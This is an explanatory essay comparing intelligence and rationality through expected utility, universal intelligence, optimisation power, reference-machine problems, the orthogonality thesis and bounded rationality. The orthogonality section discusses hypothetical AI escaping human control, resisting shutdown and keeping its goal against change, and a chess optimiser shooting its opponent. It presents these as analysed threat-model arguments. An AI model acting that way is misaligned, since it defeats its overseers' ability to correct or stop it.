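# Are Intelligence and Rationality Distinct? Optimisation, Bounded Rationality and Goal-Directedness

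## What do "intelligence" and "rationality" mean, and why might they be the same thing?

Intelligence and rationality are the two usual words for being good at thinking and acting. Economists and philosophers have written mostly about rationality, and psychologists and computer scientists mostly about intelligence, but it is not obvious that these are different things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes rationality as one of the most central concepts in its field and one of the least well defined, and notes that some people use the word interchangeably with intelligence. In ordinary speech, however, people do distinguish the two, as when they call the same person brilliant and irrational.

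Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, compared two definitions from the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, in a post there titled *What is the difference between rationality and intelligence?* General intelligence is the "ability to efficiently achieve goals in a wide range of domains". Instrumental rationality is the art of choosing and carrying out actions that steer the future towards outcomes one prefers. Both describe getting what one wants, and Wei Dai observed that the definitions seem to make the two "fundamentally the same concept". He was mainly interested in agents in general, though he thought humans might offer a clue to the answer.

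The two definitions differ slightly. The definition of intelligence requires both efficiency and breadth. LessWrong's *Intelligence*, the wiki page it comes from, shows why breadth matters using Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was better than Kasparov at achieving its goal in chess, but Kasparov would have won at nearly anything else, so the page describes him as more intelligent. The definition of instrumental rationality doesn't require breadth, so playing only chess wouldn't make Deep Blue less rational. This difference could mean that intelligence and rationality are separate concepts, or that they are one concept that people sometimes apply to a single task and sometimes to many.

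### The basic terms

An agent is anything that one views as receiving observations and producing actions. A thermostat qualifies because it registers a temperature and switches a heater. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian deliberately leave the agent's internal workings out of the definition because their first concern is what the agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all".

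A policy is the rule that takes an agent's past observations to its next action. For the thermostat, it might be "below 19 degrees, heat; otherwise, don't". Russell and Subramanian call this the agent function and distinguish it from the program that produces it. Two chess programs could have the same policy even if one searches millions of positions and the other looks up every move in an enormous table. Russell and Subramanian's formalism also lets an agent do nothing while it is still computing. A chess program that would find the perfect move but needs 10<sup>50</sup> times too long therefore has, in practice, a policy of doing nothing.

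A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. Not every set of preferences allows one. Somebody who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no utility function, because the number for tea would have to be higher than itself. The kind of consistency this person lacks is called coherence. According to Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, the standard economic theory requires that an agent can compare any two options, does not both prefer and disprefer the same one, and never has circular preferences.

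Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory averages. The expected utility of an action $A$ is the utility of each situation $S$ that might result, weighted by its probability:

$$\hat U(A)=\sum_S p_A(S)\,U(S)$$

A driver on her way to give a talk sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds to decide whether to take the last exit. *Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015) uses this example for a slightly different purpose. Suppose, using Doyle's figures, that staying on the road has a 0.1 chance of a result worth 5 to her and a 0.9 chance of one worth 7. The expected utility of staying is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8. If taking the exit is certain to lead to a result worth 6, she should stay. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, as if computing it took no time.

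An agent can be perfectly rational without knowing everything, because its choices are judged by the probabilities it assigns. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a pedestrian who sees no traffic, starts across the street and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was still rational, because rationality depends on expected success given what the pedestrian had perceived.

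Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals, given what one believes. On Doyle's account, the agent doesn't have to work out which actions those are. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion with the same tastes can be choosing perfectly rationally. So can a fixed rule that always gives the same answer, on the occasions when that answer is the best one. We wouldn't call such a rule intelligent, so if a single lucky choice were enough for rationality, the two concepts would differ. The AI Alignment Forum wiki page *Rationality*, whose definition Wei Dai quotes, removes most of this difference by applying the word only to ways of thinking that result in true beliefs and good decisions. Rationality is then a lasting tendency of the agent, which makes it look like an ability again.

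Epistemic rationality requires that beliefs fit the evidence and that confidence match accuracy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, gives a simple example in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* If you believe your room has a bookcase and it doesn't, you will be disappointed when you go to fetch a book. People make a subtler error in psychology experiments when they rate "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more probable than "Bill plays jazz". The first statement cannot be more probable, because every accountant who plays jazz plays jazz, or in symbols $P(A) \geq P(A,B)$. Accurate beliefs usually help an agent get what it wants, though according to the Alignment Forum page, a false belief might occasionally help more.

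Last, an optimisation process is any process that reliably brings about outcomes ranking high in some ordering, whether or not it represents that ordering. For example, natural selection produced beavers that build good dams, though it has no representation of a dam. The term is useful here because it lets us discuss every kind of goal-achieving without first deciding whether to call it intelligent, rational or neither.

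### How the words drifted apart

Wei Dai offers a historical explanation for why there are two words and two research communities when the definitions nearly coincide. People who studied rationality started from reasoners with unlimited computing power and have been working down towards realistic ones, while AI researchers started from narrow tasks on weak machines and have been working up. On this account, the distinction may disappear when the two approaches meet.

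The history mostly supports him. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions will choose as an expected-utility maximiser would. The result holds however long the maximising takes. Gershman and colleagues write that for decades afterwards many AI researchers judged probability and utility too simplistic and too computationally demanding, and turned to theorem-proving and rules of thumb instead. Opinion changed only in the late 1980s. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote both the textbook and the 1995 paper, recalls in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that when he was a student at Stanford, people had arguments for why probability could not work in expert systems. Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks, a compact way to represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, convinced him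 that those arguments were wrong.

Wei Dai's picture leaves out that early AI had its own theory of rationality. Russell and Subramanian trace it to John McCarthy, who held in 1958 that an agent should take any action it believes is certain to achieve one of its goals. This standard comes from logic and doesn't account for trade-offs or probabilities. Doyle complains that a reasoner guided only by logic would draw endless sound but worthless conclusions, because logic provides no way to rank one sound inference above another. So the fields were divided partly by a disagreement about what rationality is, which faster computers would not have resolved.

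Psychologists took a different approach to defining "intelligence", based on test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and he inferred a general factor behind the scores. Lancaster University's glossary entry *g* traces factor analysis in psychology to this work. In 1923 Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He admitted that the definition was narrow but thought it the only rigorous place to start. Psychologists studied "rationality" separately, through errors of judgement such as the one about Bill, and the psychologist Keith Stanovich has since argued that intelligence tests do not measure it.

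These test scores describe differences among people, which limits what they can show about agents in general. *General intelligence*, a later wiki article, compares the general factor to a "Fly-Q" that predicts which pigeons fly faster than others. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane needs to know how birds stay in the air at all, which a Fly-Q doesn't explain. Similarly, a factor that separates one schoolchild from another isn't necessarily what separates people from chimpanzees, or a capable machine from a useless one.

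### Four answers

The simplest answer to Wei Dai is that intelligence and rationality are the same concept under different names. Russell holds something close to this view. He takes intelligence to be the ability to act successfully, and says that economists have called the same thing rationality and control theorists have called it optimal control. His own refinement is bounded optimality, which means running the best program that a given machine can run. In 1983, Doyle had already proposed defining AI as the computational study of rational behaviour. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "something like instrumental rationality", by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

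Bostrom can say this only by setting aside the sense of "rational" that requires sensible goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a twinge on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man might still plan flawlessly around the preference and so be highly intelligent. If rationality requires sensible goals, then, it differs from intelligence almost trivially. Wei Dai asked the harder question of whether intelligence differs from *instrumental* rationality, which takes goals as given. Bostrom allows for some difference even there, remarking in passing that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

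Another answer is that rationality is one part of intelligence. Wei Dai starts from the economist Robin Hanson's argument that there may be no simple theory of how to achieve arbitrary goals with limited computing power. In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson argues that brains and software both get smart by accumulating many tools, none of them fully general. If so, Wei Dai suggests, rationality might be one module among many, which looks for and corrects systematic departures from the ideal in the others' work. The idea of a correcting module is Wei Dai's, and Hanson's argument does not depend on it.

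A commenter on Wei Dai's post proposed the formula "Intelligence = Rationality + Other Stuff", where the other stuff includes handling many kinds of input and having plenty of processing power. The commenter's example was an agent that plays a solved game such as noughts and crosses perfectly. It is perfectly rational because it makes no mistakes, but it can take in only positions on a small grid. This view is quite different from the module view, though it sounds similar, because rationality here means making no mistakes given one's goals and resources. That is a feature of how the whole agent behaves, not a part that could be removed.

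The most popular reply in the discussion treats intelligence as a resource and rationality as its good use. It compares intelligence to firepower and rationality to aim, or intelligence to an engine and rationality to driving. These analogies assume that one can measure the resource separately from its use. One can measure an engine on a test bench, but it is less clear how to do the equivalent for a mind, since every test of thinking requires the mind to apply its thinking to something. Using a mind well is also itself a mental task. The driver approaching the jam has to decide how long to deliberate, how far ahead to plan and even what to think about, and Gershman and colleagues treat these as further decisions that she can make by weighing expected utilities. One commenter concluded that rationality might just be intelligence applied to one's own intelligence. If that is right, the resource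 view is close to the view that there is only one concept.

Finally, the distinction between intelligence and rationality might apply only to people. Someone who had compared the two to muscles and gymnastics, when pressed for definitions, replied that intelligence is a faculty people are born with and rationality is a set of techniques they can learn. That describes how human abilities arise, and it need not be true of a machine that can rewrite its own code. Another LessWrong thread, *Rationality vs. intelligence*, makes the same assumption. Its opening post supposes that a person with an IQ of 100 who studies the site for a year will still have an IQ of 100, and asks how many points that year's learning is worth. (The poster estimated less than one.) The thread is a collection of hunches, so it is evidence of little beyond how people use the words. The human-only view also assumes that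 machines don't waste mental energy, a premise its defenders tend to skip. One of them says that a perfect Bayesian machine would waste none, so its intelligence and rationality would go together. That may be true, but actual machines are not perfect Bayesians and may have wasteful habits of their own.

### Different concepts, or properties that come apart?

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of whether "intelligence" and "rationality" mean different things with the question of whether actual systems can have a lot of one and little of the other.

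Whether intelligence and rationality mean the same thing is a separate question from whether they always occur together. In a standard philosophical example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" mean different things even if every animal with one has the other. Intelligence and rationality could likewise be distinct ideas that always rise together, because whatever makes a system good at solving problems also makes it good at serving its goals. Bostrom draws a similar distinction between what is possible in principle and what is easy in practice. He claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, but notes that this doesn't make every combination easy to build.

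A physicist who does superb research but loses her savings at roulette doesn't prove that intelligence and rationality are distinct, though it is tempting to think she does. Both may be the same ability to achieve goals, which she has a great deal of in physics and little of in a casino. Kasparov and Deep Blue already showed that one ability can vary this much from task to task. To establish that there are two concepts, one would need to show that her losses reflect something other than a weak spot in a single general skill.

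Yudkowsky is impatient with disputes about the word "rational", and invites readers to replace it with the nonsense word "foozal" throughout his essay and see whether anything changes. Two people might be able to settle the conceptual question of whether intelligence and rationality are the same by agreeing on how to use the words. But their agreement wouldn't settle the question about actual systems, which is whether a machine that gets better at solving problems also gets better at pursuing its goals.

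## Is intelligence the same as skill at achieving goals?

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) makes the best case that intelligence is the same as skill at achieving goals. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what they had in common. Some were of little use. Defining intelligence as abstract thinking leaves abstract thinking to be defined, and defining it as having knowledge would seem to make a library intelligent. Many of the others describe some kind of success, such as getting on in one's culture or solving hard problems. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to the definition that puzzled Wei Dai, except that they deliberately leave out efficiency.

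They then turned this definition into an equation, which lets us work out what the most intelligent possible agent would be like and compare it with a perfectly rational one.

### Universal intelligence

An agent in this framework is a policy, π, which takes turns with an environment, μ. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns nothing. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

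Legg and Hutter use reward in place of a goal because they wanted a measure that would work for animals and machines as well as for people. We can't tell a cat what we want it to do, but we can give it food when it does it. The agent's task is always to get as much reward as possible. How it does this depends on the environment, which might reward it for winning at chess or solving a puzzle.

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that policy π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so $V_\mu^\pi$ is always between 0 and 1. Without this limit, suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another earns 0.2 per turn for 80 turns of exploring and 1.0 per turn from then on. After 100 turns the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer is ahead by 936 to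 about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards matter. With the limit, the way each environment spreads its rewards over time determines how much they matter.

Legg and Hutter also needed a way to combine the scores from different environments. They include every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could work out. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

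Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can loop a trillion times and print a zero each time. A long record of coin flips usually has no description much shorter than itself. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The universal intelligence of a policy, Υ(π), is the weighted sum of its scores over the set E of all admitted environments:

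$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others. A generalist scores 0.6 in each. Their totals are:

$$\text{specialist: } \tfrac12(1)+\tfrac14(0)+\tfrac18(0)=0.5$$

$$\text{generalist: } \tfrac12(0.6)+\tfrac14(0.6)+\tfrac18(0.6)=0.525$$

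The generalist wins narrowly. It would lose if it scored less than about 0.57 in each environment, so the equation doesn't guarantee that a generalist will beat a specialist. But the specialist scores this high only because the one environment it does well in is the simplest. If that environment had a weight of 1/8, the specialist would get 0.125. Deep Blue scores even lower, because the rules of chess take many bits to describe and the one environment it excels in therefore has a tiny weight.

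Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the actions that have earned rewards after each observation. It picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A version that remembers the last two turns does better, because it can handle an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down". A version that also plans two turns ahead can learn to climb a playground slide, which gives no reward on the way up but a large one on the way down.

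AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It starts from the simplicity weights above, considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, since no program can compute K for every environment. AIXI is also perfectly rational, with the reward as its utility and the simplicity weights as its initial probabilities. So the most intelligent possible agent, on this definition, is perfectly rational, which is the strongest reason to think that intelligence and rationality are the same.

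Intelligence and rationality are also alike in that bad luck doesn't count against either. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. An intelligent player will have noticed this by the thirteenth note and will say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, just as Russell and Norvig consider the pedestrian in their example rational even though a falling cargo door hit him.

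### Optimisation power

Universal intelligence needs an environment that supplies rewards. Yudkowsky wanted a measure that would also apply to things like natural selection, so in *Optimization* (2008) he counts outcomes instead. We rank all the possible outcomes by the preferences of the process in question, see which one it achieves, and ask how rare it would be to do at least as well by picking an outcome at random. The logarithm turns this into bits:

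$$\text{optimisation power}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

An agent that reaches the 4th best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes has hit a target of 4 in 1,024, or one in 256. Since 256 is 2<sup>8</sup>, this is 8 bits of optimisation power. Reaching the best outcome would be 10 bits, and 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

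Counting outcomes avoids a problem with comparing utilities. If we multiply all of an agent's utilities by 5 and add 3, its preferences stay the same, so we can't use the average utility it achieves to judge whether it is doing better than an agent with different goals. It is easier to compare how rare each agent's achievement is by that agent's own ranking, though this depends on how likely we assume each outcome would have been otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this assumption explicit by starting from a default distribution, which might describe what we would expect if the agent did nothing.

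A program can exert many bits of optimisation power without being intelligent, as an example from a commenter on one of Yudkowsky's posts shows. Suppose a program has to output ten million binary digits in which all neighbouring digits match. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. If the digits instead have to make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file, far more strings qualify, so the task takes fewer bits, yet it is obviously harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because we see the solution immediately, and that something guessing whole strings blindly would find a song first. That is true, but it means optimisation power measures how small a target is, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a thinking agent to hit.

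Yudkowsky doesn't equate the two either. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" adds breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch a beaver and then build a dam too. "Efficient" takes account of resources. Natural selection produced the butterfly, but it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards. He proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. This also suggests an answer to Robin Hanson, who asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, since money also lets people bring about unlikely things they want. A billionaire who gets the house she wants has spent more than someone who gets an equally good house by clever bargaining.

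### A perfect player of one small game

The perfect noughts-and-crosses player from the discussion of Wei Dai's post seems rational, but we would hardly call it intelligent. Its intelligence is also low by Legg and Hutter's equation, because it gets a full score in one environment and very little in most others.

Someone who thinks intelligence and rationality are the same concept can reply that this compares the player's rationality in one game with its intelligence in all of them. Suppose the player is in the coin-guessing game and two heads come up on nearly every one of the first hundred tosses. If it keeps guessing zero because that output used to mean "top left corner", it is ignoring evidence and missing out on reward, so it is irrational in the coin game as well as unintelligent.

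This reply isn't entirely convincing. The player may be unable to make sense of the coin game, and failing for that reason isn't normally irrational. A person who speaks no Hungarian isn't irrational for losing an argument in Hungarian. We ordinarily call agents irrational to criticise how they use the abilities they have, whereas we can call them unintelligent simply because they lack an ability. Treating intelligence and rationality as one concept removes this distinction. That may matter little for agents in general, because there is often no good way to tell whether a program failed because it lacked an ability or because it misused one.

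### Counting the cost

Yudkowsky's division of optimisation power by resources causes a different problem. Suppose a system achieves 8 bits of optimisation power with one unit of computing time, and 16 bits with three units. With the extra time it can hit a target of one in 65,536 instead of one in 256, so it has become much better at achieving its goals. But the quotient has fallen from 8 to about 5.3. If intelligence is this quotient, it has gone down while skill at achieving goals has gone up, so they can't be the same. The result is odd in any case, because the system may be the same program running for longer.

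Hanson objected that dividing by resources made little sense, and suggested using economists' production functions, which describe how output depends on each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that division was "a very naive method". He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thought the 80-bit mind was probably better designed, because outcomes that good are much rarer. He wasn't persuaded that production functions would help, because they work best when inputs and outputs are interchangeable, like barrels of oil, and a mind's memories and ideas are not.

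He fell back on comparing minds that have the same resources. Human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments would far outdo natural selection, so they are more intelligent than it is. This gives only a partial ordering, which means some pairs can't be ranked. In the example above, we can't rank a system that reaches 8 bits in one unit of time against one that reaches 16 bits in three. But if two systems both get three units and one reaches 16 bits while the other reaches 12, the first is more intelligent, at least at that task.

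Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by leaving resources out of their definition. They say that adding a resource limit would be "either superfluous, or wrong". It would be superfluous if every real agent has limited resources anyway, and wrong because we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent because its brain is smaller. Their equation does favour agents that learn quickly from little data, which brings it slightly closer to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills.

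A measure of intelligence that ignores resources counts some strange agents as intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that if a machine can solve a huge range of problems, they don't care whether it uses a table. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later proved that such a table could score as close to AIXI as we like. Its version of the measure gives distant rewards very little weight, so the table only needs to contain what AIXI would do for some large number of turns, after which the agent can do anything.

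None of this separates intelligence from rationality, because rationality comes in the same two versions. Perfect rationality ignores how much computation an agent needs, so a lookup table can be perfectly rational, just as it can be intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense. Bounded optimality compares programs on the same machine, much as Yudkowsky compares minds with equal resources. The example with 8 and 16 bits seems to separate the concepts only because it accounts for resources when measuring intelligence but not when measuring goal-achievement.

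### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program for something depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter's K requires a reference machine. This is a particular universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine usually seems harmless, because one universal machine can always imitate another by running an extra piece of code, which adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program's length. This is good enough for prediction, because a predictor that uses the wrong machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

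Leike and Hutter showed that agents which act have no such protection. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they consider an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives it any reward again once it deviates. They call this permanent lack of reward "hell". Their dogmatic prior is a set of initial probabilities that gives this environment a very large weight.

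How strongly the agent believes in the threat depends on a number ε that we choose. With ε = 0.01, an agent that has conformed so far is about 99% sure that deviating would lead to hell, so it can expect at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, from deviating. It conforms as long as it would expect more than 0.01 from conforming under the original probabilities. It never discovers its mistake, because an agent that always conforms gets the same observations whether or not the threat is real.

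An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as any agent can when we measure it with the original reference machine. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, it correctly predicts only a third of the digits in a binary sequence, which is worse than random guessing. The measure can also be manipulated, because for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that policy nearly the highest possible score.

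Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine could change the relative scores of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural one would be. The physicist Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they can imitate one another, and found that the weights do not converge. We could instead require the machine to be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but we would then have to choose the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out. Bad machines can also be fairly close to good ones. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic machine with ε = 1/1,024 needs at most ten extra bits to run the good machine's programs.

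Practical tests don't avoid this problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, developed a prototype that evaluates real agents, but any such test has to use some particular machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step, the appeal to Occam's razor, though it welcomes relating intelligence to performance in decisions across many environments. Without Occam's razor, the equation still needs weights, but Legg and Hutter's reason for favouring simple environments is gone.

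Leike and Hutter present their results as a problem for AIXI and for the measure, but the results are also a serious problem for the view that intelligence and rationality are the same. The dogmatic AIXI is perfectly rational given its beliefs, and nothing it observes counts against them. Yet its intelligence, measured with the original machine, can be close to the minimum. So perfect rationality doesn't guarantee intelligence unless rationality also requires sensible starting beliefs.

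One could add that requirement, since many people would say that somebody with a perfectly consistent paranoid delusion isn't rational. But then one has to explain what makes starting beliefs sensible, which is much the same problem as finding a natural reference machine. Expected utility theory evaluates an agent using the agent's own probabilities, while universal intelligence uses the probabilities of whoever is doing the measuring.

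### Does intelligence include judging ends?

All of these measures take the agent's goals as given. Some people think an intelligent agent would also notice when a goal isn't worth pursuing.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. He uses "intelligence" to mean only instrumental reasoning, and a search for the best means can serve any end. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his book, adds that we tend to expect intelligent machines to be wise and benevolent because we think of intelligent humans that way. Human minds are only a small part of the space of possible minds, so this expectation may be a poor guide to machines.

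Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that an ambiguity in the word "intelligence" undermines the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with what they call the singularity claim, that AI may become superintelligent and humans would then lose control of it. They argue that the singularity claim requires general intelligence, because a machine that escapes human control must be able to step outside its task and consider whatever might be relevant, which they describe as widening the frame. In their view, the orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, which pursues a goal without reconsidering it.

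If "intelligence" changes its meaning in this way, the conclusion doesn't follow. We could equally argue that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so there are no dark feathers. Müller and Cannon hold that if the word keeps one meaning throughout, one of the two claims is false. A generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goal and might give it up, while one with only instrumental intelligence would keep its goal but wouldn't escape our control.

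Cannon posted the argument on LessWrong as *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* and invited readers to find mistakes in it. The main answer available to defenders of the orthogonality thesis is that instrumental reasoning can widen the frame by itself. Yudkowsky remarks that in real life, plucking the opponent's queen off the board or shooting the opponent is a creative way to win at chess. A machine that thought of this would be reasoning far outside the game without asking whether winning was worthwhile. It could also work out that it can't win if somebody switches it off.

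An agent can also think about its goal without changing it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to care about human welfare instead. It judges this option by the standard it already has, which is the number of paperclips. A version of itself that cared about people would make fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. Bostrom argues that agents with almost any final goal would have a similar reason to preserve it.

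The central question is whether an agent must always judge a goal by the goals it already has. People sometimes abandon an ambition because they come to see that it wasn't worth having, which looks like a counterexample. A defender of the claim would say that they judged the ambition by other things they already cared about, such as their friends or their health. It is hard to think of a case that would settle this, since we can nearly always explain a change of mind by some earlier concern.

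Defenders can also do without the word "intelligence". In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky says that it is enough to speak of a powerful optimisation process when asking whether an AI could harm humanity, since it could wipe us out whether or not it was "really intelligent". Using "optimisation power" in both the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis removes the ambiguity. The remaining disagreement is about whether a machine that never questions its ends could become powerful enough to escape human control. Müller and Cannon think it couldn't, but this is a prediction about machines, and analysing the word "intelligence" won't tell us whether it is correct.

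A further defence tries to show directly that highly intelligent agents with strange goals are possible. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* begins with AIXI, which could in theory pursue essentially any goal, and argues that physically possible agents could do so too. It then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Starting from AIXI won't persuade someone who thinks that intelligence includes judging ends, because they have no reason to accept that AIXI is intelligent.

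Such a person might argue that there are truths about what is worth doing, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them as it would discover the truths of physics. They might add that anyone who really grasps that something is worth doing has at least some motivation to do it. If these claims are true, a brilliant machine that wants nothing but paperclips is impossible. It would either not know that paperclips hardly matter, which would be a large gap in its understanding, or know this and begin to want something else.

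Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often deny that grasping a moral truth is enough to motivate an agent. Following David Hume, they hold that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. A machine might know more about ethics than any human and use this knowledge only to predict how people will behave. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A moral belief might motivate the machine slightly, but a much stronger desire could outweigh it. Or the machine might have flawless instrumental rationality but lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral truths.

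Critics rightly object that this last suggestion defines intelligence in a way that excludes the faculty in dispute. But the definition describes a real ability, and the argument from moral truths gives no reason to expect a machine without the moral faculty to be worse at predicting, planning or achieving its goals.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also criticises people for defending the modest claim that such minds are possible and then arguing as if they had shown something stronger about the AI we are likely to build. That is a reasonable objection to some arguments about risk, but the modest claim is enough to answer the conceptual question. If even one possible agent could be superb at achieving worthless goals, then skill at achieving goals doesn't include judging them.

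Someone might still prefer to use "intelligence" for both abilities together. Intelligence would then be broader than instrumental rationality, but not entirely separate from rationality, because "rational" has a broader sense too. Parfit called the man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays irrational, however well he plans. People who consider the paperclip maximiser unintelligent because of its goals would presumably call it irrational for the same reason.

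## What is rationality for an agent with limited time and memory?

AIXI is perfectly rational, but no computer can run it, and perfect rationality is unattainable even on much smaller problems. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) repeats the statistician I. J. Good's example of a bet on the millionth digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes every digit, so a perfectly rational person would stake any amount of money on the right one. Most of us would refuse the bet or spend a while calculating first, and it seems harsh to call that irrational.

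Icard nevertheless thinks the perfect standard has some force. If a chess player has a winning move, she has an excellent reason to play it even if she can't find it, and sometimes it takes a lot of effort to work out what one ought to do. A common objection appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* discusses as a possible constraint on theories of rationality. But the chess player can make the winning move, since she only has to push a pawn. She just can't follow a method that reliably identifies it. So if the principle excuses anyone, it excuses people whose methods are as good as they could manage, and we need a way to tell which methods those are.

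Rationality for agents with limited time and memory is usually called bounded rationality. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, it has since been used for a wide range of accounts. Some researchers use it for the ways in which people fall short of perfect rationality, while others use it for a separate standard that limited agents might meet. Habryka and Demski, in *Bounded Rationality*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, take the second view and call it "a type of rationality, not a type of irrationality". We use the term in this second sense because we want to know whether a limited agent can be fully rational without being very intelligent.

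### Settling for good enough

Simon had already set out the main idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists at the time assumed that a person could rank every outcome consistently and calculate which option would lead to the best one. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is complicated. He proposed treating an agent's limits as part of the problem it has to solve. An animal's top speed restricts what it can do, but we don't call the animal irrational for not running faster. Limits on calculation could be treated the same way, as part of the "environment" an agent must adapt to, even though they are inside the agent.

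Simon's best-known suggestion is satisficing, which means searching until one finds an option that is good enough. The agent sets an aspiration level, sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. In Simon's example, somebody selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. She doesn't need to estimate the probability of every possible offer, because she can take the first one that reaches her level. She would presumably prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon argued that offers often arrive one at a time, and she has to accept or refuse each one before she sees the next.

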